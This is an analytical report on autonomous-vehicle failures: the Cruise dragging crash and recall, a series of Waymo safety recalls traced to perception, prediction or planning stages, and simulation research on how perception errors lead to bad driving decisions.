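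Because of the third error, the system missed a chance to reverse the decision. A wide-angle camera on the car's left side kept the pedestrian's feet and lower legs in view from the collision to the final stop. The system briefly detected her legs while she was under the car but didn't classify or track them. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, argues that recognising them would have prevented the dragging without any extra sensor under the car. He infers that the training data contained no such images. This is plausible, but Exponent's published text doesn't discuss the training data or establish that recognising the legs would have cancelled the manoeuvre.

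The car had reached 7.7 mph when a different safeguard intervened. The pedestrian's body was resisting the car's motion, and 3.8 seconds after the collision the traction control system detected wheel slip. The left rear wheel began turning at a different speed from the other three, and at 5.8 seconds the software switched the car to a degraded mode meant for system malfunctions. The car stopped at 8.8 seconds. Cruise had programmed its cars to continue for up to 100 feet in search of a place to pull over, so this check on the car's own condition shortened the dragging, though it never identified the cause.

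### What recall 23E-086 changed

Cruise filed its recall in November 2023 with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. Recall 23E-086 covered 950 units of the driverless software, all of which had the defect. Cruise defined the defect by its outcome, saying that the car may pull over when it should stay still, such as after hitting a pedestrian who is low on the ground in its path.

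Its account of the remedy is very short. Cruise had updated the Collision Detection Subsystem, and with the update the car "would have remained stationary" on 2 October. Cruise had installed the update in its supervised test cars and promised to install it in the driverless fleet before returning that fleet to service.

Several different changes would fit this description. Engineers might have improved the estimate of where an impact occurred on the car, which would correct one of the recognition errors. Or they might have programmed the car to stay still after any contact with a presumed pedestrian, or whenever the object's track was unreliable. The car could then still mistake frontal impacts for side impacts, but the mistake would no longer make it move.

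None of these changes would by itself help the perception system track a person thrown into the road by another car, or recognise legs sticking out from under the vehicle. Cruise's safety and engineering teams had raised this problem the day after the crash, when they asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a "hot fix", a rapid repair, to improve the detection of pedestrians under the car or beyond its immediate surroundings. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided that the data did not justify a shutdown. The recall filing mentions neither this improvement nor a correction to the map. In a later blog post, Cruise wrote that it had updated the software "to address the underlying issues", without listing them.

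The recall therefore probably corrected the car's response in this situation but left much of the recognition problem in place. Correcting the response first may have been the safer choice. Keeping the car still until someone has checked underneath it protects against many kinds of misreading, including unforeseen ones, whereas a detector trained on protruding legs could still miss a person in another position. The drawback is that more robotaxis stand in traffic after minor bumps.

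Cruise also estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur because of the subsystem once every 10 million to 100 million miles. It based this on past driving data and simulations that it did not publish. Quinn Emanuel put Cruise's total driving at over five million miles. The chance of at least one such crash in five million miles is about 40 percent at the higher rate and about 5 percent at the lower rate. One crash can't show which rate is closer to the truth, but it makes the lower one harder to believe.

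Driving experience won't settle it either. NHTSA opened an investigation on 16 October 2023 into whether Cruise's cars took enough care around pedestrians, and closed it because of the recall. By then, according to ABC News' *NHTSA closes preliminary investigation into General Motors' Cruise robotaxis*, Cruise had ceased operations and no version of its driving software remained on public roads.

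### What Exponent saw and what the public can check

Exponent had far better evidence than any outsider. Its staff inspected the car, interviewed Cruise engineers and spent several days replaying the recorded perception, prediction and planning data frame by frame. They found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, so the system seems to have worked as designed, but the design was inadequate for the situation.

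Even so, Exponent relied on information from Cruise, which was paying for the work, and could not guarantee that this information was complete. It also did not have time to evaluate every relevant part of the software. Koopman recommends assuming that both reports present the events as favourably to Cruise as possible, although he considers the basic facts sound enough to learn from.

The published version omits much of the reasoning between the data and the conclusions. Cruise blacked out the titles and nearly all the text of two sections of about seven pages each, one on the collision and one on the car's response. It also blacked out most of the explanation of how the system scored severity and matched it to a response, along with the criteria for where the car was allowed to pull over. Smith, in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, notes that Cruise concealed even how many exterior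 camera views the car could record, and asks what the company could possibly gain from that.

Official filings fill few of these gaps. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* for the Cruise recall, the "Description of the Cause" is "NR", presumably "not reported". NHTSA could request information that the public doesn't see, and in its *Information Request ID PE23018-02* (2023) it asked Cruise for more details about how the software behaved near pedestrians.

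Cruise's first two crash reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and the agency's *Consent Order* imposed a $1.5 million civil penalty. Cruise later admitted to filing a false report and agreed to pay $500,000 (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

Outsiders can trace how misplacing the pedestrian led the system to infer a side impact and pull over, and the recall filing matches this account. They can't verify that the label the system gave her was irrelevant, or that the map error worked as Exponent describes. They also have no explanation for why tracking broke down after the Nissan hit her, or why the system never classified her legs, though Cruise and Exponent may have known more.

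The pedestrian's position at the moment of impact is uncertain. According to Exponent, she landed face down on the road, which fits its explanation that the lidar could barely detect her. But in Cruise's internal interview notes, a remote operator described seeing her thrown onto the bonnet of the Cruise car, where she would probably have been easier to detect. Koopman accepts that account, though the operator may have confused the two cars. Quinn Emanuel was unable to interview the remote operators, and Cruise has not published the frame-by-frame data that could settle the question.

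## Robotaxi safety recalls, 2024 to 2026: which stage went wrong

Cruise's recall 23E-086 described a car that misread a collision and kept driving, but gave little indication of which part of the software had changed. Waymo's filings are often more informative. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counted the company's June 2026 recall as its sixth, and two more followed in November. Several of these eight recalls contain enough detail to place the failure at a particular stage. Nobody can do that just by watching the car, because a robotaxi that drives into floodwater may have missed the water or detected it and kept going.

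Waymo writes these filings itself, which limits their value as evidence. Like Cruise, Waymo gave no cause under "Description of the cause" in its filings on a towed pickup, school buses, a flooded road and the first freeway closures. Readers have to infer the cause from the descriptions of the defect, the events and the remedy.

The recalls also concern rare failures in a fleet with a good crash record. Waymo reported no injuries from the incidents involving the towed pickup, the school buses or the freeway closures of autumn 2026. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) cites Waymo's estimate that, through the end of 2025, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers in the same cities. The article also reviews 78 serious crashes reported over seven months and finds the reports consistent with Waymo's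 figures. In 48 of those crashes, another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind.

However, a low crash rate is weak evidence about some of these recalls, because it doesn't count a car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone, and the data end soon after Waymo launched its freeway service in November 2025.

### Four failures at different points

The simplest failure is a missed object. In May 2025, Waymo recalled the software of 1,212 cars because it sometimes failed to detect thin barriers, according to NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*. The cars had run into chains and gates. KTVU's *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes* reported that Waymo knew of 16 such collisions between 2022 and 2024, none of which caused an injury.

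NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes how two Waymo cars hit the same towed pickup in Phoenix in December 2023. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards. The pickup's trailing wheels pointed to one side, so it rolled at an angle and stuck out into the next lane, where a Waymo car approaching from behind hit it with its front left corner. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the pickup.

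Waymo described the defect as an incorrect prediction of the towed vehicle's motion, which implies that the cars had detected the vehicle. Waymo didn't explain the wrong prediction in its filing. One likely reason is that the towed vehicle, unlike most vehicles, wasn't traveling in the direction it pointed. Both cars ran the same software and met nearly the same scene, which makes the repeat collision less surprising.

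On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), it detected water that was potentially too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. This suggests that the failure came after perception, in planning, although the word "potentially" leaves some doubt. If the system couldn't judge the depth, slowing down may have been its normal response to an uncertain detection, and a better depth estimate might have made it stop.

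Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely, while it worked on a permanent fix. This interim remedy did not require knowing which stage had gone wrong.

Recall 26E087, filed in November 2026, concerns an instruction that the system recognised but did not retain. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* describes the incident, based on Waymo's filing. On 8 May 2026, a police officer directing traffic at a junction signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it stopped at the line. Cross traffic then hid the officer from its sensors. When the junction looked clear, the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports that Waymo found the system did not adequately maintain an officer's instruction while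 the officer was temporarily out of sight.

A crash report that Waymo submitted in May 2026 probably describes the same collision. In the copy published as Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped at a junction where police were directing traffic, then proceeded after the cross traffic cleared. An officer had directed the other car to enter the junction. The report does not mention anyone signalling the Waymo to stop. According to the recall, the failure came after the system had recognised the officer's gestures, though someone who read only the crash report would reasonably suspect that it never recognised them.

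It still isn't clear from press accounts of the filing which component lost the instruction. The tracker may have dropped the hidden officer's track, and the instruction with it, much as Uber's software discarded a pedestrian's history when it changed her label. Or the planner may have required a visible signal at every moment. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November.

| Recall | What the system got right | What went wrong | Likely stage |
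|---|---|---|---|
| Chains and gates, May 2025 | Not reported | Failed to detect thin barriers | Perception |
| Police officer, 26E087 | Recognised the signal and stopped | Did not keep the instruction while the officer was hidden | Tracking or planning |
| Towed pickup, 24E-013 | Apparently detected the pickup | Predicted its motion wrongly | Prediction |
| Flooded road, 26E026 | Detected water and slowed | Did not stop | Planning, perhaps with an uncertain depth estimate |

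A better detector would probably have prevented the collisions with chains and gates, but it would have done little to keep the cars from hitting the towed pickup, which they had apparently already detected.

### A new prediction method meets an old rule

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo cars in Austin and Atlanta repeatedly drove past school buses that had their red lights flashing and the folding stop signs on their sides extended. All 50 US states require drivers to stop in this situation. In many cases the car slowed or stopped correctly before setting off again.

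NHTSA began investigating because of a media report from Atlanta, summarised in its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). On 22 September a Waymo car approached the right-hand side of a school bus from a side street and stopped. It then steered round the front of the bus, near children getting off, and drove down the other side past the stop arm.

Waymo first told ConsumerAffairs (*How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*) that the car had approached from an angle where it could not see the bus's lights and stop sign. That could explain why the car set off, but less easily why it kept going past the extended arm on the bus's left.

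By December Waymo had a different explanation for the wider pattern, set out in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The steps were:

1. The car stopped, or began to stop, for the school bus.
2. A new method for predicting what other road users intended led the system to conclude that it might be blocking the bus or another "priority vehicle".
3. An existing feature, designed to avoid holding up vehicles such as public buses and school buses, called for the car to move.
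4. The car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

Waymo's software had contained the priority-vehicle feature before, but the behaviour appeared only with the release of 20 August 2025, which introduced the new prediction method. Most of the fleet received that release in mid-September, and Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September. (This is also the date of the Atlanta incident, but the filing doesn't identify the two as the same event.)

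The earlier release had the same rule but predicted intentions differently, so it provides a rough comparison. The comparison is only rough because a software release usually changes many things at once. School buses are also scarce in summer, although Waymo had driven through earlier school years.

Waymo doesn't report whether the new predictions were wrong. A bus driver loading the last child may well be about to pull away, and the new method may have predicted this better than the old one. If so, engineers could compare each prediction with what the bus did next and find no errors. The fault would be in a rule that allowed the car to give way to a bus by driving past its stop arm.

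Machine-learning engineers have long warned that changing one learned component can change the behaviour of the whole system. Engineers set the rules and thresholds of later stages to suit an earlier stage's usual outputs, including its usual errors. Replacing the earlier stage shifts those outputs in many situations at once, so a rule that was harmless before can lead to a wrong decision, even if the replacement is more accurate on average. The school bus recall fits this warning closely, although Waymo's filing doesn't specify whether the new prediction method was learned.

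Testing the new prediction stage by itself would probably have missed the problem. Testing the whole system would have found it only if a simulated car waited at a school bus in circumstances that triggered the priority rule.

Ordinary driving was unlikely to reveal the fault quickly either. In October 2025, NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week. Waymo linked 12 police citations to the fault, all within about seven weeks, or roughly one per 1.2 million miles. The real error rate must have been higher, since many passings would not have led to a citation, but the error was still rare for any single car.

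According to Waymo, the remedy stopped the system from prioritizing getting out of a vehicle's way over staying still for a school bus with active signals. The filing mentions "other enhancements" around school buses but no correction to the prediction method. If the predictions were wrong, they may have stayed wrong but no longer affected this decision. Cruise's remedy may have worked the same way.

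### School buses after the update

Waymo installed the update between 5 and 17 November 2025. On 20 November, the Austin school district wrote to the company that five incidents had occurred that month after Waymo reported making changes, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* (2025). Some of these incidents may have involved cars that had not yet received the update.

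That explanation can't account for the incident on 1 December, when a Waymo car passed a school bus that had been standing with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute while students boarded. The incident led to Waymo's 20th citation in Austin that school year, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

Nine days later Waymo filed its recall, which attributed 12 citations to the priority-vehicle fault. Even if all 12 were from Austin, Waymo had not linked eight other citations there to that fault. Those eight might have had a different cause, or Waymo might not have finished analysing them. Either way, the diagnosis explained a particular behaviour in a particular range of software, but did not fully explain why Waymo cars passed school buses.

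The clearest evidence of another route to the same outcome is an incident on 12 January 2026. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026) describes how an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on a multi-lane road. Three human drivers passed the bus in another lane. The Waymo sent a question to remote assistance, a service in which people advise the car from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"

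Another driver passed the bus. Then an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo set off and passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. The car behind the Waymo followed.

In this case, the software stopped the car and asked for help, and a human made the recognition error. Once the system accepted the human's answer, driving on was the expected plan, since drivers don't have to wait for a bus without active signals. The priority-vehicle rule does not appear to have played a part, so it isn't clear that the December remedy would have helped.

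The NTSB's preliminary account doesn't explain why the agent said no or why a single answer was enough to release the car. The agent may have had a poor camera view or been misled by seeing other vehicles drive past. Both questions concern the remote service and its connection to the planner, so engineers who searched only the perception, prediction and planning code would miss them.

By late January the Austin school district had documented 23 incidents, and its spokesperson said they had continued after the recall (Education Week, 2026). Waymo had claimed in December that its updates made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. The 12 January incident gives that comparison some support, since five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus. That doesn't make it legal for the Waymo to pass, or show whether the remedy worked.

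In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall's remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that most of the school bus incidents occurred after Waymo said the remedy was complete. *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Engadget) reports that the agency also wants to identify what caused those later incidents.

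Most of the incidents came after the update, but this doesn't by itself prove that the update failed. Only about two months passed between the broad release of the faulty software and the end of the update, and Waymo's cars have been encountering school buses for much longer since then. The rate per encounter could have fallen while the total kept rising. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, though the period includes the summer holidays, and later software changes may be the reason for any improvement.

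NHTSA and the NTSB are also investigating a January 2026 collision near a school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA's *PE26001 Open Resume* (2026) describes a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. According to the NTSB, the Waymo was travelling at 17 mph and braked before hitting the child, who reported minor injuries. Neither account describes a failure at a particular stage, so it would be premature to count this as a recognition error.

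### Closed freeway lanes, April to July 2026

Waymo's freeway recalls are harder to diagnose because the company gave two explanations. In the first version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed on 17 June, Waymo wrote that its cars might enter construction zones and drive through them at speed. It said this could happen because the system wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone.

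A robotaxi driving into a closed lane looks the same to an observer whether perception or planning failed. If the system recognised the closure but ranked another hazard above it, the error was in planning. If it never recognised the closure, perception failed first, and the planner lacked the information it needed to keep the car out.

The recall followed 13 events. One occurred on 11 April and five on 19 April in Phoenix, where cars drove past signs closing freeway ramps. The filing is fairly clear about these six, stating that the cars "did not recognize" the signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it introduced measures to make the cars more aware of closures.

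On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The "and/or" explanation applies to these cases. The cars' path between the cones suggests that the system detected them as objects to avoid, but it may not have recognized that the row of cones closed the lane. In that case, an engineer might find every cone correctly placed in the object list even though recognition had failed.

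CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* includes an account from Elliot Slade, a passenger in a car that police chased through a construction zone in May. Slade described merging lanes, construction signs and police lights, and said the car sped up. His account shows how badly the system handled the scene, but a passenger can't tell whether it failed to recognise the zone or sped up to avoid another hazard.

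The 13 events are probably not independent evidence, because 12 of them happened on two days. As with the towed pickup, several cars running identical software may have met the same road layout and made the same mistake. Such clusters can help engineers trace a fault, since each car records a slightly different view of the scene. Data from a car that handled the same closure correctly would help even more, but Waymo didn't report in its filing whether any car did.

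Waymo's description of the planned remedy in June was vague, but the amended *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* of 2 July is more specific. The new software improved the recognition of freeway construction zones and gave them more appropriate priority over other hazards. It also slowed the car whenever the system detected that the car might be in one, and improved the response to emergency vehicles there. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars away from planned construction and make more remote assistance available.

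Waymo addressed both explanations at once. That is sensible if the aim is to prevent another incident quickly, and slowing down in a suspected zone helps whichever explanation is right. But later success or failure can't show which diagnosis was correct. Waymo kept the "and/or" in its amended filing, two weeks after the original. It may have found different causes in different cars among the seven, or both problems in the same car, or it may have preferred wording broad enough to cover anything it discovered later.

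### The closures return

Freeway service began to resume on 25 June, and every driverless car had the new software by 29 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that eight more Waymo cars entered closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November.

On 6 November Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars could operate, so that they would encounter fewer freeway closures. Three days later, three more cars entered coned-off construction areas (Infobae, 2026). Waymo added further restrictions on 10 and 11 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety", and the company suspended freeway trips nationwide.

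The resulting recall, 26E086, covered 4,488 vehicles. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 events. It told Engadget that the two November recalls were "standard steps" in refining its technology (*Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*). As of 30 November, Waymo had no permanent remedy for vehicles driving into closed lanes, and its interim remedy was to keep them off freeways.

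California's decision also followed a different kind of incident, in which a Waymo car tried to get past police who were conducting a traffic break. In a traffic break, patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. Hogan writes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the first one he met as a driver confused him, though he stayed behind the police. Such a closure may have no cones or signs, and the system has to work out from the patrol cars' movement that nobody should pass. A detector trained to recognise construction zones might therefore help very little.

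### Was the first diagnosis wrong?

The recurrence shows that the June remedy did not reliably keep Waymo's cars out of closed lanes. The diagnosis behind the remedy could still be right, because Waymo may have identified the right weaknesses and only partly corrected them. The diagnosis would also be hard to disprove with any new closed-lane incident, because it already allowed for bad recognition, bad priorities or both.

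The three cars that entered marked construction areas on 9 November are the best evidence against the first remedy, because the June software was supposed to recognise such areas and give them more weight. The eight earlier events are harder to interpret because Tiền Phong describes closures marked by cones, patrol vehicles or construction vehicles, a wider range of markers than the signs and cones of the spring.

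There are other reasons to think the autumn events may have had partly different causes. The June recall covered only Waymo's fifth-generation system, while the November recall also covered the sixth. The fleet had grown, and the software had presumably changed again over the summer. The June filing referred to construction zones, while Waymo's new description refers to closed freeway lanes in general, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

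The published accounts also mention no closure events between the return to freeways in late June and 1 October. If there were none, the June remedy may have worked for three months until a new release or new kinds of closure exposed another weakness. But Waymo may have started its count on 1 October, in which case we can't infer anything from the gap.

In June, Philip Koopman, the self-driving safety specialist who analysed the Cruise crash, had already argued in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that the company had applied quick fixes to flooded roads, school buses and construction zones, kept driving, and then seen further incidents in all three cases. He doubted that any operator could track every hazard in real time and keep its cars away. The events of 9 November support him, since they came three days after Waymo had tried to do that. They are weaker evidence about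 the driving software, because a restriction of this kind can fail just because Waymo doesn't know where a lane is closed.

Koopman also asked whether the trouble with these fixes was a surprise downside of Waymo's move to end-to-end machine learning. The question is reasonable, because it may be harder to fix one behaviour of such a network without disturbing others. But Waymo's best-documented failure, the one behind the school bus recall, involved a changed prediction method and a separate existing feature, which is a familiar hazard in a pipeline of distinct components. The freeway filings don't describe the software in enough detail to show whether end-to-end training played a part.

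Waymo could learn more by replaying the spring closures with the software its cars were running in October. If the car still entered the closed lanes, the June remedy had failed in the scenes that prompted it. If it stayed out, the autumn events would need a separate explanation. Engineers could then mark a lane as closed in the planner's input and see whether the car still entered it, which would separate a failure to recognize the closure from a failure to respond to it. The public accounts of the recalls mention no such test.

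## Experiments that feed planners wrong perception

Waymo's filings did not make clear whether its cars failed to recognise closed freeway lanes or recognised them and drove in anyway. Researchers using a simulator can avoid that ambiguity because they choose the recognition error. They know what is on the simulated road and what list of objects the planner received, so they can compare the driving with and without the error. This comparison measures how an error spreads into driving decisions, but doesn't explain why a perception system would make the error.

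### Replacing perception with a model of its errors

The usual tool is a perception error model, which stands in for both the sensors and the recognition software. Piazzoni and colleagues set out the approach in 2020, and later papers write it as:

PEM(W) = W + ε

Here W is the true list of objects, ε is the error, and the planner receives the result. (The plus sign is loose, since ε can also delete an object, invent one or change a label.)

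The model saves a lot of computing because the simulator doesn't have to produce realistic camera images and laser points. Piazzoni and colleagues let the error depend on time, the object, which sensors cover the object's location, and conditions such as fog. For their experiments, they wrote simple errors by hand and fed them into Baidu's Apollo, bypassing Apollo's own perception.

Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) modelled a real detector's errors in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*. They ran the detector over labelled recordings and trained a small network on the results. The network predicts how likely the detector is to find an object and how far off the position will be, based on the object's position, size, heading and class, and how much of it is hidden. It uses no information about pixels or the detector's internal workings, so it can describe unexplained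 errors as well as explained ones, provided they occurred often enough in the recordings.

### The same miss rate with very different danger

Suppose a detector runs ten times a second and misses a particular car in 5% of frames. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing the car in ten given consecutive frames is 0.05¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹³. With one car constantly in view, a gap that long would begin about once in 34,000 years.

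Now suppose misses come in runs, so that after one miss the detector misses the next frame with probability 0.9. The probability of ten misses in a row is then 0.05 × 0.9⁹, or about 2%. To keep the average miss rate at 5%, a new run can start after only about one in 190 successful frames. Gaps are rarer than before, but they last ten frames on average, and one lasting at least a second begins about every 52 seconds.

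Both detectors have the same miss rate, so a score based on that rate is the same for both. But a car travelling at 15 metres a second covers 15 metres during a one-second run of misses. Such runs are also more realistic to assume, because many causes of a miss, such as low sun or a van in the way, last longer than a tenth of a second.

A tracker can keep an object through short gaps in detection, but the tracker in Sadeghi and colleagues' system deletes an object after one second without a detection. It would almost never delete the car in this example if misses were independent, but it would do so regularly if they came in runs, and the planner's input would then show an empty road.

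Piazzoni and colleagues tested how gaps in detection affected a simulated car that approached another vehicle and followed it to a red light. They generated the misses with a two-state Markov chain, a random process that switches between "detected" and "missed" with fixed probabilities, so they could vary the share of time in each state separately from the average length of each stay, which ranged up to ten seconds. They ran each setting at least 30 times, with the vehicle ahead travelling at 7, 10 or 15 metres a second.

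Raising the detection rate reduced collisions only until the rate reached about 75%. The length of the gaps between detections mattered far more. Even with a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if the gaps were short enough. These results come from one version of Apollo in one kind of scene, so 75% is not a general safety threshold.

### Controllers designed around the gaps

An error model can also help engineers design a controller. In *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance behind the car ahead. Their model switches at random between detecting and missing that car, and adds noise to the measured distance and relative speed.

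During a missed detection, the paper's controller ignores the measured distance and responds only to an estimate of relative speed. It can't correct a wrong distance then, so it relies on detection returning soon enough. The paper derives a condition under which the average squared deviation from the desired distance and speed stays below a fixed limit.

That condition depends on the switching rates, the vehicle's dynamics and the controller's settings, but not on the amount of noise. In this model, misses can therefore make car-following unstable, while noise only makes it less precise. The companion paper, *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles*, adds a bounded bias, such as from a sensor that always reads slightly short. Its stability condition doesn't depend on the noise or the bias either.

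Yan and colleagues then compared their controller with three common driving methods, one based on rules, one on a standard car-following model and one on learning. Their switching rates imply that perception missed the car ahead about 11% of the time in the easier tests and 43% in the hardest, with an average gap of a quarter of a second in both. All four methods coped with the lower miss rate when the car ahead held a constant speed. Only the new controller remained stable when the miss rate was higher and the car ahead varied its speed. The other three failed, with collisions after about four and seven seconds.

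The comparison favours the new controller, because its designers knew the error statistics in advance. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that real error rates may change with weather, traffic and light. Their controller also changes its settings when perception loses the car ahead, so it has to detect the miss. That is reasonable when a car it has been following vanishes from the list of detected objects, but if the system has never detected a pedestrian, nothing vanishes to reveal the miss. A limit on the average squared deviation also doesn't rule out a collision on a particular drive.

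### Perception that scores well and still causes a crash

Sadeghi and colleagues looked for the smallest perception errors that would make a planner fail. They tested two planners in five simulated traffic scenarios, using BEVFusion, a current detector, as a guide to realistic errors. Before starting, they adjusted the system until 100 random samples from their error model caused no collision in any scenario.

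Their search had three steps:

1. Hide one vehicle from the planner for the whole run, and repeat for each vehicle, to find those whose absence causes a collision.
2. Shorten the hidden stretch by repeated halving until it is only just long enough to cause the collision.
3. Restore some of the missing detections with small errors in position and heading, and keep the change if the perception score rises and the car still crashes.

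The researchers injected the errors directly into the object list, whereas someone attacking a real car would have to produce them through its sensors. The main perception measure was the nuScenes detection score, which combines how many objects the detector finds with how accurately it places and measures them, and is 1 for a perfect detector.

| Scenario | Missed detections after step 2 | Missed detections after step 3 | Average position error after step 3 | Final perception score |
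|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a car | 172 | 148 | 0.06 m | 0.81 |
| Following a car that overtakes | 69 | 67 | 0.00 m | 0.94 |
| Overtaking a stationary car | 63 | 22 | 0.10 m | 0.96 |
| Right turn | 70 | 27 | 0.02 m | 0.97 |
| Left turn across traffic | 48 | 1 | 0.06 m | 0.98 |

In the left turn, the planner crashed the car after one missed detection out of 390, with the other detections off by an average of six centimetres. It was much harder to make the planner fail in the simple car-following scenario, perhaps because the car only had to adjust its speed.

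Most of the errors that caused collisions scored better than 99% of BEVFusion's results on real recordings. The researchers also tried a stricter score that penalises the longest continuous gap in a track. With this score, the search replaced most missed detections with errors in position and heading, concentrated when the vehicles were close. Only two missed detections remained in the overtaking scenario and six in the right turn, and most results scored better than all of BEVFusion's results on the recordings. Penalising gaps therefore lowers the score for long runs of missed detections, but dangerous errors in position and heading can still score well.

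The comparison with real scores is less alarming than it looks. The search usually left vehicles that played no part in the collision almost perfectly perceived, which raised the overall score, whereas a real detector makes some errors on everything. The other vehicles also followed fixed paths, so no simulated driver braked to avoid the car. (The researchers saw little difference from full simulation in these scenarios.)

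The injected errors were quite ordinary under the error model, falling between the 95th and 99th percentiles of its likelihood scores. But given the true scene, the model treats each frame's error as independent of the last. It therefore can't show how likely a real detector's errors are to repeat or drift steadily in one direction, as some of the injected errors did. The 100 random samples used to tune the system had the same weakness.

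The collisions also depended on a particular combination of errors. When the researchers altered the errors slightly at random, most collisions disappeared, even though the perception scores stayed high. Any one dangerous combination may be very rare, but there could be enormously many, and nobody can add up their probabilities. Sadeghi and colleagues conclude that they can't show whether the total risk is above or below a given safety limit.

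Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2024) argue in *EMPERROR* that earlier error models treat each object separately and leave out important kinds of error. For instance, real camera-based detectors often report the same car twice at different distances, and may misplace a whole group of objects together. The paper's model learns such patterns for the whole scene from the outputs of a particular detector.

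They imitated three detectors and searched among the errors that were plausible under the model. These errors raised the collision rate by up to 85% for a planner trained to copy human drivers. This result makes it less likely that the failures Sadeghi and colleagues found came only from a crude error model. Because the errors were deliberately chosen, the result doesn't estimate how often the planner would crash in ordinary driving.

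### Scoring an error by how much it changes the plan

If perception scores are a poor guide to driving, one remedy is to score each error by its effect on the planner. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed a measure called planning KL-divergence, or PKL. They run a planner twice, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and compare the results:

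PKL = Σ D( p(x | true objects) ‖ p(x | detected objects) )

The planner assigns a probability p to each position x the car might occupy at a future moment, and the sum covers moments in roughly the next four seconds. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another: D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) ln[P(x) ÷ Q(x)]. If the detections are perfect, PKL is zero.

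In a simplified example with two possible positions, a planner given the true objects assigns a 90% probability to driving on and 10% to stopping. A falsely detected truck directly ahead reverses those figures, which gives a divergence of 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9), or about 1.76. A falsely detected parked car behind changes them only to 88% and 12%, for a divergence of about 0.002. A standard score would count one false object in each case.

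Philion and colleagues trained their planner on the recorded paths of vehicles in nuScenes, a public set of driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. When they deleted vehicles from the object list, PKL rose most for vehicles that were close or moving fast, while the nuScenes detection score hardly changed. A leading detector's worst error by PKL was a false object just in front of the car, which made the truck ahead appear to be reversing.

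They also chose 75 scenes in which the two scores disagreed about which set of errors was more dangerous, and asked online workers to judge. Of 730 responses, 79% agreed with PKL. This is evidence that PKL matches human intuition, though some comments suggested that the workers had misunderstood the task. Nobody tested whether the errors the workers picked would cause more crashes.

The main objection to a planner-based score such as PKL is that it inherits the planner's faults. If a planner responds too weakly to pedestrians, a missed pedestrian barely changes its plan, and the error gets a good score. Philion and colleagues claim only that their planner is good enough to rank errors sensibly. They also accept that PKL may undervalue some detections. In the scene with the best PKL score, the detector had reported several people who weren't there. This made no difference to a car waiting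 at a light, but it could matter to a taxi looking for its passenger.

Piazzoni and colleagues placed a pedestrian in the middle of the road and added various errors to the pedestrian position that Apollo received. The errors made little difference to safety, because Apollo's planner couldn't handle the scene even with perfect perception. A score based on safety in that scene would have made the errors look harmless.

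*Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) proposes another score of this kind and accepts that the score depends on the planner. It recommends verifying the planner before using it to judge perception, and comparing only scores from the same planner. This is sensible for a company choosing between two detectors for its own car, but it rules out a universal ranking of detectors.

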